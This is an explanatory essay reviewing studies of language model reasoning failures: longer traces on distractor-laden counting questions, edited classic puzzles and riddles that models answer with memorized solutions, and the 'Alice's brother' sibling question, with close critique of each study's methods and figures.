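The resulting illusion can be large. Suppose a model gets confused in 30% of its attempts, its confused attempts always run longer than the others, and it answers wrong exactly when it is confused. The shortest of five attempts is then wrong only if all five are confused, which happens 0.2% of the time. The longest is right only if none are confused, which happens 17% of the time. Accuracy would fall from 99.8% for the shortest traces to 17% for the longest, although length caused none of the errors. Asking this model to write more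 would leave its overall accuracy at 70%.

The set budgets avoid this problem because the researchers chose them, used the same questions for each, and included every attempt in the averages, confused or not. So unless it was chance, the request for more reasoning must have caused Opus 4 to do worse with a larger budget.

A model told to use thousands of tokens to count two pieces of fruit may infer that the question has a catch. Gema and colleagues partly addressed this with a third set-up, in which the prompt gave a token budget but said that the model did not need to use it all. All the Claude models still did worse on the numerical questions as their traces got longer. With code distractors, Opus 4's decline was smaller than before, so the order to use every token had probably caused part of the earlier decline.

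R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most striking result in the study, but it is the weakest evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. The fall appeared only in the free samples, where confusion can make a model both reason longer and answer wrongly. R1 showed no clear trend when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

The researchers' 200 "zebra puzzles", in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which of several neighbours plays tennis, support the same conclusion. Without a set budget, all nine models did worse on their longer traces. With set budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally did better with more reasoning, while the other results were mixed. If length itself were the problem, bigger budgets should have hurt these four models too. The longest traces without a set budget contained a lot of second-guessing, which is what a solver who has lost track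 of the clues would produce. The researchers prefer a different explanation, that a set budget may discourage aimless exploration, but the results fit both.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports a related contrast on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and split them at the median length for that question. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were less consistent, meaning that the model spread them over different options instead of repeating one. Giving the model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made its errors slightly more consistent. This suggests that when the model sets its own reasoning length, that length partly reflects how the attempt is going.

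Other reports of longer reasoning doing worse are also open to this objection. *Know When to Stop* (2026) grouped 960 traces from a small Nemotron model on the 2024 AIME by length. Accuracy fell steadily as the traces got longer, and the paper concludes that the extra computation was largely unproductive. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same correlation across several studies.

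### Models that abandon correct answers

A more direct test is to stop the same model at many points and ask for its answer each time. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *When More Thinking Hurts* with two open-weight 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model was about to stop before reaching its budget, they added the word "Wait" to its trace to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they ended the trace and took its answer.

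On 60 AIME problems, the R1 version scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The other model peaked at 47.6% and ended at 45.8%. Most of the benefit came early. On a separate set of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings, accuracy on the easiest peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept improving until about 8,000.

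Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong between one budget and the next. They report that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens on. They read 80 of the harmful changes. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining ten its text became repetitive or unfocused.

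The published counts are inconsistent, however. Each is supposed to include every change between its starting budget and 16,000 tokens, so the count from 1,000 tokens should contain everything in the count from 12,000. But the count from 1,000 has 31 harmful changes, and the count from 12,000 has 79. The count from 12,000 also has 55 more harmful changes than helpful ones, although the model had only about 33 of the 60 problems right at 12,000 tokens. The counts may cover more than one run per problem, but that would not explain why the earlier count is smaller. The R1 version's accuracy also fell by only 0.9 percentage points, less than the 1.7 points that one problem is worth.

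The study is good evidence that extra reasoning brings less and less benefit, and weaker evidence that it does harm. Its method also has a drawback, because "Wait" prompts the model to doubt the answer it just gave. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers looked at 312 traces that had passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting and found similar accuracy at similar lengths. But most of those traces came from hard problems, so it is still unclear whether accuracy depended on the length of the reasoning or the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a cause. Nobody seems to have tried their method on the fruit questions, where it would show how often a model reaches 2 and then abandons it.

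### Counting tasks where thinking helps

Thinking improves some kinds of counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 short records, such as audit scores for cities, in long passages of unrelated text and asked models how many there were. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in all 12 comparisons of open-weight models with and without it.

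Without thinking, in passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median model was right every time with three records, 30% of the time with ten and never with 20. With thinking, the models listed the records one by one. Inside Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma model, some of the attention components, which control how much each part of the text influences the next token, focused on each record in turn. The running count was also much clearer in the models' internal values. A simple classifier identified the current count from Qwen3-8B's values 98% of the time during thinking and 46% of the time without it.

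Accuracy still fell when many records were spread through a long text. Shan and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up over many steps, which also seems to happen when models count letters in a paragraph.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found a similar benefit in a different task. They showed seven open-weight models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had come up more often. Without thinking, the models did about as well as guessing and relied too heavily on the last few letters. With thinking, they gave nearly equal weight to every letter and did better at every sequence length. The reasoning traces got longer as the number of letters grew, because the models went back and recounted the letters.

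In some conditions, a fifth of the letters were distractors that matched neither target. These distractors did not make the direct answers worse, and the traces stayed about the same length.

Both tasks contain plenty of irrelevant material, so its presence alone cannot explain the failures on the fruit questions. The tasks differ in how much a reasoning trace can help. When the model has to go through 20 records or 40 letters, writing them down prevents omissions. The model has already counted two pieces of fruit once it has read the first sentence, so only the distractors are left to reason about. A passage from an essay also contains nothing that the model could mistake for the answer, whereas the fruit questions contain "13%" and "no more than 38".

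A list seems to help only if the model can mark its place in it, and models could not do that with Dai and Fan's rows of identical items.

### Newer tests and missing baselines

Researchers have since found the effect in more practical settings, though not yet with the strongest models of 2026. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests, ranging from science questions to customer service tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents added, and to 48.0 with misleading material written to resemble the question. With distractors present, accuracy also declined as the traces got longer. The doubt about confusion applies here too if the models chose those lengths themselves.

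In the same study, standard reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's average score with random documents from 35.7 to 38.1. Adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the trace raised it to 55.5. With the misleading material, the extra reward raised the score only from 31.5 to 33.4. These results suggest that part of the weakness comes from training that ignores what the trace contains, but that distractors resembling the question need some other remedy.

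Model size may also matter. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this and helped only larger ones. If the same holds for the fruit questions, the leading models of 2026 may no longer have the problem.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the fruit questions on those models. The questions and code are public, so a rerun would be easy, but the result would be hard to trust. The data carries an identifier so that developers can keep it out of training, but any model trained on text about the study may still have learned that the answer is always 2. A new version would need fresh wording and answers that vary.

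It would also need a human baseline, because Gema and colleagues measured none. Extra distractors lengthen the traces and lower the scores while the question stays the same, and they take this as evidence that models and people perceive difficulty differently. This assumes that the distractors don't make the question harder for people too. Most adults would surely say that an apple and an orange make two fruits, but some might hesitate after five sentences about probabilities, especially when the prompt tells them to "calculate". The question about rooms is even less certain, since the text mentions one room without saying that there are no others. Someone could reasonably call it a trick question or say that it lacks information, but would score zero.

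## Famous puzzles edited until they are trivial

When given the question about a room of people who might share a birthday, models solved the famous birthday paradox, though they only had to count rooms. Malek and colleagues built a dataset around this kind of mistake in the same paper as their letter-counting test. It pairs famous puzzles with "unpuzzles", versions edited to have an obvious answer. The chameleon puzzle is its main example.

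### Two versions of the chameleon puzzle

The original puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, which can never all end up the same colour. The proof uses remainders after division by 3. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colours and adds two to the third. Losing one and gaining two have the same effect on a remainder, because they differ by 3. So every meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount, and remainders that start out different stay different. The starting remainders are 1, 0 and 2, so no two counts can ever be equal. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero.

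In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons, so they pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all 47 end up maroon.

OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to the unpuzzle, but it got there by way of the original proof. Writing $P$ and $Y$ for the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, it defined a quantity that no meeting can change:

$$S = P + 2Y \pmod 3$$

At the start, $S$ is the remainder when 45 is divided by 3, which is 0. If all 47 chameleons were the same color, $S$ would be 2 for purple, 1 for yellow and 0 for maroon. Since only maroon matches the start, o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon.

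This argument has a gap, because a matching $S$ shows only that a maroon ending is not ruled out. Three purple chameleons alone also have an $S$ of 0, but they stay purple because they have no chameleon of another colour to meet. In the original puzzle, the same calculation proves that no single-colour ending is possible, since $S$ starts at 1 and all three endings give 0. o1 reused the famous method and reversed its conclusion, without mentioning that two of the groups were equal in size.

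Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has no reasoning training, also used remainders. It miscalculated the remainder for 47 as 1 and answered that a single colour was impossible, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

### Scores on 97 pairs

The researchers collected 97 puzzles from Wikipedia and puzzle websites and wrote a trivial version of each by hand, called an unpuzzle. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers, and each changes the state of every locker whose number is a multiple of their own. Ten lockers end up open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, so 50 stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 for both versions.

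Four people graded only the models' final answers, not their reasoning, so o1's chameleon reply counts as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the gap between the two versions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Reasoning model | Puzzles | Unpuzzles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| o1 | yes | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
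| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | no | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

Every model did worse on the easier version. The four reasoning models averaged 88.9% on the puzzles and 64.2% on the unpuzzles, a gap of about 25 points. The other six averaged 73.7% and 30.9%, a gap of about 43 points. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran with thinking off, had a smaller gap than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 97 questions, a score near 60% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the unpuzzle scores of o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too uncertain to rank.

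Malek and colleagues give different gaps in their text than in their table, ranging from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also write in that passage that the models did better on the unpuzzles, when the models did worse. The passage may date from an earlier round of results, and the table is more reliable because it matches the rest of the paper.

All these scores are lower than they would be for a random set of edits, because the instructions for writing an unpuzzle included checking that large models still gave the original solution, and changing the edit if they didn't. This probably lowered scores most for the models the writers used for checking.

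### Answers copied from the original

A wrong answer on an unpuzzle could be an ordinary mistake. To see how many errors came from the original puzzle instead, the researchers checked the models' solutions for steps or assumptions that belonged only to that puzzle. In the worst cases, which they call delirium, a model gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

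Of o1's 97 solutions, 38 contained material from the original puzzle. Six of these still reached the right answer, ten went wrong in some other way, and 22 were delirium, meaning that o1 recited the old solution. Delirium accounted for more than half of o1's 39 errors on the unpuzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were similar, with 20 cases of delirium among 36 errors. GPT-4o used material from the original in 76 of its solutions, and 31 of its 78 errors were delirium. The researchers left out o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer, but noted that their wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

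A model can copy the familiar answer even when the question states the correct one. A problem from psychology describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be a bank teller and a feminist. The first is at least as probable, because it includes every case of the second. The unpuzzle adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. o1 set out the two options of the "classic form", explained the conjunction fallacy and chose bank teller.

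In other cases the models gave a made-up reason for the old answer. One unpuzzle puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. o1 answered three, as in the original, on the grounds that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. Another has four people and their supplies, 290 kg in all, crossing a river in a boat that can carry 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit and then claimed that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg. It gave five crossings instead of one.

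### The same logic in unfamiliar words

A model may fail an unpuzzle because it recalled the famous solution or because it can't do even the easy reasoning. The researchers rewrote 64 unpuzzles in a new setting, keeping the logic and the answer, to tell these causes apart. In one, an island of chameleons became a crowd of 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. A model that can solve this version but not the one about chameleons has the necessary ability, so the familiar wording must have misled it.

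All nine models in this test did better on the reworded versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66%. R1 (67% to 73%) and o3 (75% to 80%), which did best on the unpuzzles, improved least.

The way the researchers chose the items exaggerates this effect. They kept the original unpuzzles only if models failed on them. They then used o1 and a Gemini Flash model to write the new versions, and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Scores would therefore rise from the original set to the new one even if memory played no part. Models that had written none of the new versions also improved, which supports the researchers' explanation, but o3's five-point gain amounts to only about three questions.

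Recall also doesn't explain many of the errors. o1 still got 41% of the reworded questions wrong, although they had trivial answers and no famous source. Models make mistakes on variations of problems that were never famous, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has.

The scores on the 64 items don't fit the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got six of the 97 original puzzles wrong in the first test, so it can't have missed more than six of these 64. Here it scored 72% on the originals, which is 18 wrong. The researchers may have run the models again and marked the answers automatically. The three versions can still be compared fairly within this test if they were all marked the same way.

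In one comparison on the 64 items, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, which goes against the idea that reasoning helps. The thinking model scored 36% on the unpuzzles and 48% on the reworded versions, while the ordinary model scored 53% and 70%. The reasoning models in the 97-item table are mostly newer and stronger than the others, so their better scores could come from something other than reasoning.

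### Infertile rabbits

A more careful comparison switches thinking on and off in the same model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 edited questions based on ten classic puzzles. Where an edit left several possible answers, they added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

One of the ten puzzles is Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the edited version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs never changes. A model without reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

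In another item, an attendant must make room for a new car in an infinite parking garage that is partially full. The puzzle resembles the paradox of Hilbert's hotel, in which every guest in a full hotel with infinitely many rooms moves to the next room to free one for a new arrival, but here the attendant can use an empty space.

Each model answered every question 16 times. GPT-4o-mini then read the first 15 paragraphs of each reply and judged whether any resembled the correct solution. The researchers took a resemblance as a sign that the tested model had recognized the changed condition. The table shows both measures as percentages.

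| Models compared (direct / reasoning) | Correct, direct | Correct, reasoning | Condition taken in, direct | Condition taken in, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off / on | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 |
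| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 73.0 | 97.7 |

Four of the models could run with thinking on or off. Turning it on lowered accuracy by more than 25 points for both Qwen3 models and by 20 for Claude, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. QwQ did better than the model it came from, so reasoning training doesn't always make this problem worse.

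The Qwen3 results are the best evidence that the models override the condition rather than miss it. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B understood the condition in nearly every reply, but in about 59% of all replies it understood the condition and still answered wrongly, compared with about 22% with thinking off. These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement, which is a rough measure. They also provide little evidence about OpenAI's reasoning models, whose full traces aren't public.

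Jang and colleagues also tracked how a trace drifts back to the famous solution. They split it into paragraphs $r_1,\dots,r_p$ and turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar each paragraph was to the original solution and to the correct solution of the edited question. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

$$C = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{original}}) > \text{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{edited}})\right]$$

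If 7 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original, $C$ is 35%. Accuracy hardly changed as $C$ rose to about 40%, then fell steeply. In replies with wrong answers, later parts of the trace were more contaminated than earlier ones. This resembles Claude Opus 4's trace about the two games, in which the model reached the right answer early and then abandoned it. The measure is crude because a paragraph that mentions the Fibonacci numbers only to reject them would probably count as contaminated.

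Three patterns recurred in the contaminated traces. Some models kept reinterpreting a plain question until it had several meanings. Some assumed that the question contained a typing or translation error. Others followed only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

### Shorter reasoning and warnings about typos

Jang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B, testing them on a companion set of 84 edited mathematics problems rather than on the puzzles. The first stopped the model's trace at a fixed length and made it answer. Stopping at 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on edited AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the original AIME from 72.8% to 28.7%. To benefit from the cutoff, a user would have to know in advance which kind of problem they had.

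The second approach was to add a hint that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. The best of three versions raised accuracy to about 43% on edited AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on other edited competition problems, without lowering accuracy on the originals. Most answers to the edited problems were still wrong, and the researchers saw the same reliance on familiar methods.

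Errors in the mathematics set make these figures less reliable. GPT-4o-mini drafted the edited problems, then another model and a person checked them. But two of the six samples in the paper have wrong answers. One asks for the solutions of

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

and gives 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can equal 1/84. Because the marking required an exact match, a model that solved either problem correctly would have scored zero.

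### Phantom recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with different answers, and tested eleven models. They describe the models' accuracy on the original puzzles as nearly perfect. They use "phantom recall" to mean that a model confidently reproduces a memorized solution, or the reasoning behind it, after a change to the puzzle has made it wrong.

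Three people marked the replies of six commercial models to the variants. The best, o3, got 59.7% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Another model marked the replies of five open-weight models, which scored between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen).

The paper presents its commercial results as thinking against non-thinking, but each comparison is between different models released about a year apart, o3 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Thinking appears to win clearly. For OpenAI, 48 variants were solved only by o3 and three only by GPT-4o. Comparing different models, which was also a problem with the 97 unpuzzles, explains how this study can favour reasoning when PuzzleTrivial does not. New reasoning models beat older models on edited puzzles, but switching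 on thinking in one model often didn't help.

In one variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all walk the same way, so the probability that two of them collide head-on is zero. In the original puzzle, each ant chooses its own direction, and only two of the eight possible combinations avoid a collision, so the probability is 3/4. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 to the variant, and in one reply the model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

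Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors with a longer prompt. It told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also prohibited, among other things, memorized solutions, assumptions about missing information and "standard" interpretations that the text didn't state. The five open-weight models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the highest-scoring, Qwen, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. Because the prompt combined a procedure with prohibitions, these scores don't isolate the effect of the prohibitions.

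The researchers conclude that models do much worse than people on the variants, but they report no human score. People would probably disagree about some items. One asks a condemned man to choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters with loaded guns and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The intended answer is the first room, because the fire is in a fireplace.

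### Edited riddles in 2026

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet, changed a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave the edited versions to both people and newer models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is the next day.

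Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones, and all nine did worse on the edited ones. In 90.8% of the errors on edited riddles, the model looked for a trick that wasn't there.

The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones. Each answered six of the questions on paper, with no time limit. Averaged over both kinds, people scored 65.8% and models 67.9%, so the overall scores alone don't show how differently they did on each.

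One person in five still got an edited riddle wrong, so these questions were not trivial in the sense that nearly everyone answers them correctly. Some also seem to have many right answers, such as the riddle about what is *not* full of holes and can still hold water.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, had largely solved the problem. It scored 91% over both kinds of question, so even if it got every real riddle right, it scored at least about 82% on the edited ones, which is about the human level. Accuracy dropped most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

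These results may not apply to reasoning models, because the researchers report that no reply used a thinking mode. However, they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, and they ran the other models on default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a reasoning model in the unpuzzles study, so it and its successor may have reasoned before answering without showing it. If so, one reasoning model did best and another was among those that dropped most.

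The study also measured recall directly by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Each step up on the memorization measure multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for its edited version, so an even chance on both would become about 59% on the riddle and 43% on the edited version. This is better evidence for recall than the reworded unpuzzles, because nobody chose the riddles based on whether models failed on them.

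### Whether the model is being charitable

A more generous explanation of these results is that models take the edits for mistakes. People who retell puzzles often misremember a number or leave out a word, so a model that sees 15, 15 and 17 chameleons may assume that the user meant the famous puzzle and answer that one. On this view, the researchers marked the model wrong for a sensible guess about what the user wanted.

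Neither the reworded unpuzzles nor the memorization measure can rule out that the model assumes the user has misquoted the original puzzle. A model has to know the original to think that someone has misquoted it, so this explanation and blind recall both predict fewer errors on unfamiliar wording. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar defence, that riddle-like questions in the training data nearly always have a trick, so expecting one is statistically sensible. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this question needs one.

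The human results don't settle the question either. Only eight of 600 answers were excluded because the participant already knew the riddle. People who don't know the riddle about a horse called Sunday can't suspect that it has been misquoted. A fairer human baseline would come from people who know the original well, and some of them might also give the answer to the famous version.

Some of the models' mistakes seem to come from reasonable readings of the question. "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" is odd English, and a careful reader might well conclude that the writer meant "randomly pick a direction". One unpuzzle asks how many socks a man must take in the dark from a drawer of three colours "to have one sock for each foot". The intended answer is two, but o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair, and most people who ask about socks want them to match.

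Even if the models suspected a mistake in the edited puzzles, that wouldn't explain their false statements. In the original riddle about the condemned man, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. When the riddle was changed to three days, GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions, and claimed that three days without food would leave a lion dead or too weak to be a threat. A reader who suspected a mistake would have asked whether the user meant three years. A suspected mistake doesn't explain Claude's claim that 290 kg is too much for a 300 kg boat either.

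In some traces in Jang and colleagues' study, the model does assume a typing error, as the objection predicts, but it takes this charity too far. Getting a number wrong is very different from adding a condition, and nobody writes "permanently infertile" by accident when they mean fertile rabbits. Another question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a reasoning model treated even this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

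Qwen3-32B got more than half of the edited problems wrong even when told that the text had no typing errors, which suggests that models don't fail merely because they assume the user misquoted the problem. Some of those errors may come from faulty answer keys or from the mathematics itself, which is harder than the puzzles. Asking for the simplest valid solution is a weaker test, since only some PuzzleTrivial questions did so and the published scores don't separate them.

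A charitable reply would also tell the user about the guess. It could answer the question as written and mention that the famous version has a different answer, which would help the user whether the wording was a mistake or intentional. The reply about the ants came close, because it stated its interpretation so the user could correct it. o1's reply about Linda described the classic version and then answered it as if the user had asked it.

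## How many sisters Alice's brother has

A model that fails an edited puzzle may be repeating the solution to the famous original. In 2024, researchers from the AI lab LAION, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany and other institutions published an easy question that had no famous version for a model to recall. Alice has a given number of brothers and sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has.

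### The usual wrong answer

If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, her brother has M + 1 sisters, because Alice is one of them. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer, so if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters.

The most common wrong answer is M, the number of sisters Alice has. In one published reply about a family in which Alice has four sisters and one brother, Claude 3 Opus correctly reasoned that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but it left out Alice and concluded that he has four sisters. The prompt included an instruction to double-check the answer, and the model replied that it had done so and found no mistakes.

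The researchers made the question public in May 2024 and described it the next month in the paper *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026).

Corbidge (2023), in *How to flummox generative AI with Sally and her sisters*, reported that Vince Vatter, a mathematician at the University of Florida, had already put a related riddle to about 60 models. Sally has three brothers, each brother has two sisters, and the question is how many sisters Sally has. The answer is one, because Sally is herself one of the two sisters. The wrong answers on *Sally (a girl) has 3 brothers*, a web page of models' replies, include 0, 3 and 6.

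However, Sally's riddle requires subtracting one, while Alice's requires adding one. A model that copied Sally's method would answer M − 1 to Alice's, but the most common wrong answer was M. So memory of a known solution cannot be the whole explanation.

### Four versions and three controls

To vary the question without making it easier or harder, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers and in whether brothers or sisters come first.

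| Version | Alice has | Correct answer | Answer if the model leaves out Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

A model that can solve one version should be able to solve them all. Unlike in the counting tests with longer paragraphs, the amount of work stays the same, so a large difference in results between versions must come from something that shouldn't matter.

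Each model answered every version at least 30 times with each of three prompts. One prompt asked for a solution, one also told the model to think carefully, and one told it to write only the answer.

A model could also fail because it can't add or doesn't understand families, so the researchers wrote three control problems. These also start with Alice's brothers and sisters but end with a different question:

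- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, so this tests family relations without any arithmetic.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is N + M, which tests the addition.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, the same sum as in the main question.

Models that scored close to zero on the main question did well on the controls, and the large differences between versions of the question mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. In the controls, taking another person's point of view never changes the answer, since Alice's sister has the same brothers as Alice. The errors seem to arise when the model has to count Alice as someone else's sister.

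### Results for models without reasoning training

The top three models were GPT-4o, with 58.9% correct on average, Claude 3 Opus with 50.7% and GPT-4 with 48.0%. These averages exclude the prompt that allowed only an answer. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and many were close to zero. Cohere's Command R+ never solved the Alice problem, although it scored about 71% on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Llama 3 70B scored 93% on GSM8K and 5% on the Alice problem.

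Accuracy differed greatly between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times per prompt. With all three prompts, it was wrong nearly every time on version 3 (four sisters and one brother) and right nearly every time on version 4 (four brothers and one sister).

### Results for reasoning models

The original question had been public for months by the time the researchers tested reasoning models, so they used three newer problems. The simplest replaces siblings with male and female friends, and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. This removes a possible objection to the original, which assumes that all the siblings have the same parents. The other two problems are harder. One asks for the number of Alice's cousins, and the other describes two overlapping circles of colleagues.

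Reasoning models did clearly better than other models. Averaged over the three problems, the largest models without reasoning training scored well below 20%, while most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%.

The table gives six reasoning models' percentage scores on the friends problem and on two mathematics tests, the 2024 AIME and MATH-500 (a set of school competition problems).

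| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

Scores on the two mathematics tests poorly predict the results in the last column. The top and bottom models both started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and learned to reason from traces written by DeepSeek's models, yet the one with the better AIME score almost never solved the friends problem.

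Large differences between versions remained. On the cousins problem, R1-distilled Llama 70B was right almost every time on two versions and less than 40% of the time on another. On the colleagues problem, o3-mini at medium effort scored above 90% on one version and below 10% on another, though the two versions differed by only one number. o1-preview solved every version of the cousins problem almost perfectly, but its scores on the colleagues problem ranged from below 60% to above 80%. This last difference is less certain, because with 30 attempts per version, a gap of 20 points could be chance.

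### Why a swing is stronger evidence than a low average

A low average could mean that the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or the model lacks the skill. Each of these problems should affect all four versions about equally. But GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on version 4, so it could interpret the question as intended and work out the answer. Its near-zero score on version 3 shows that it didn't do so reliably.

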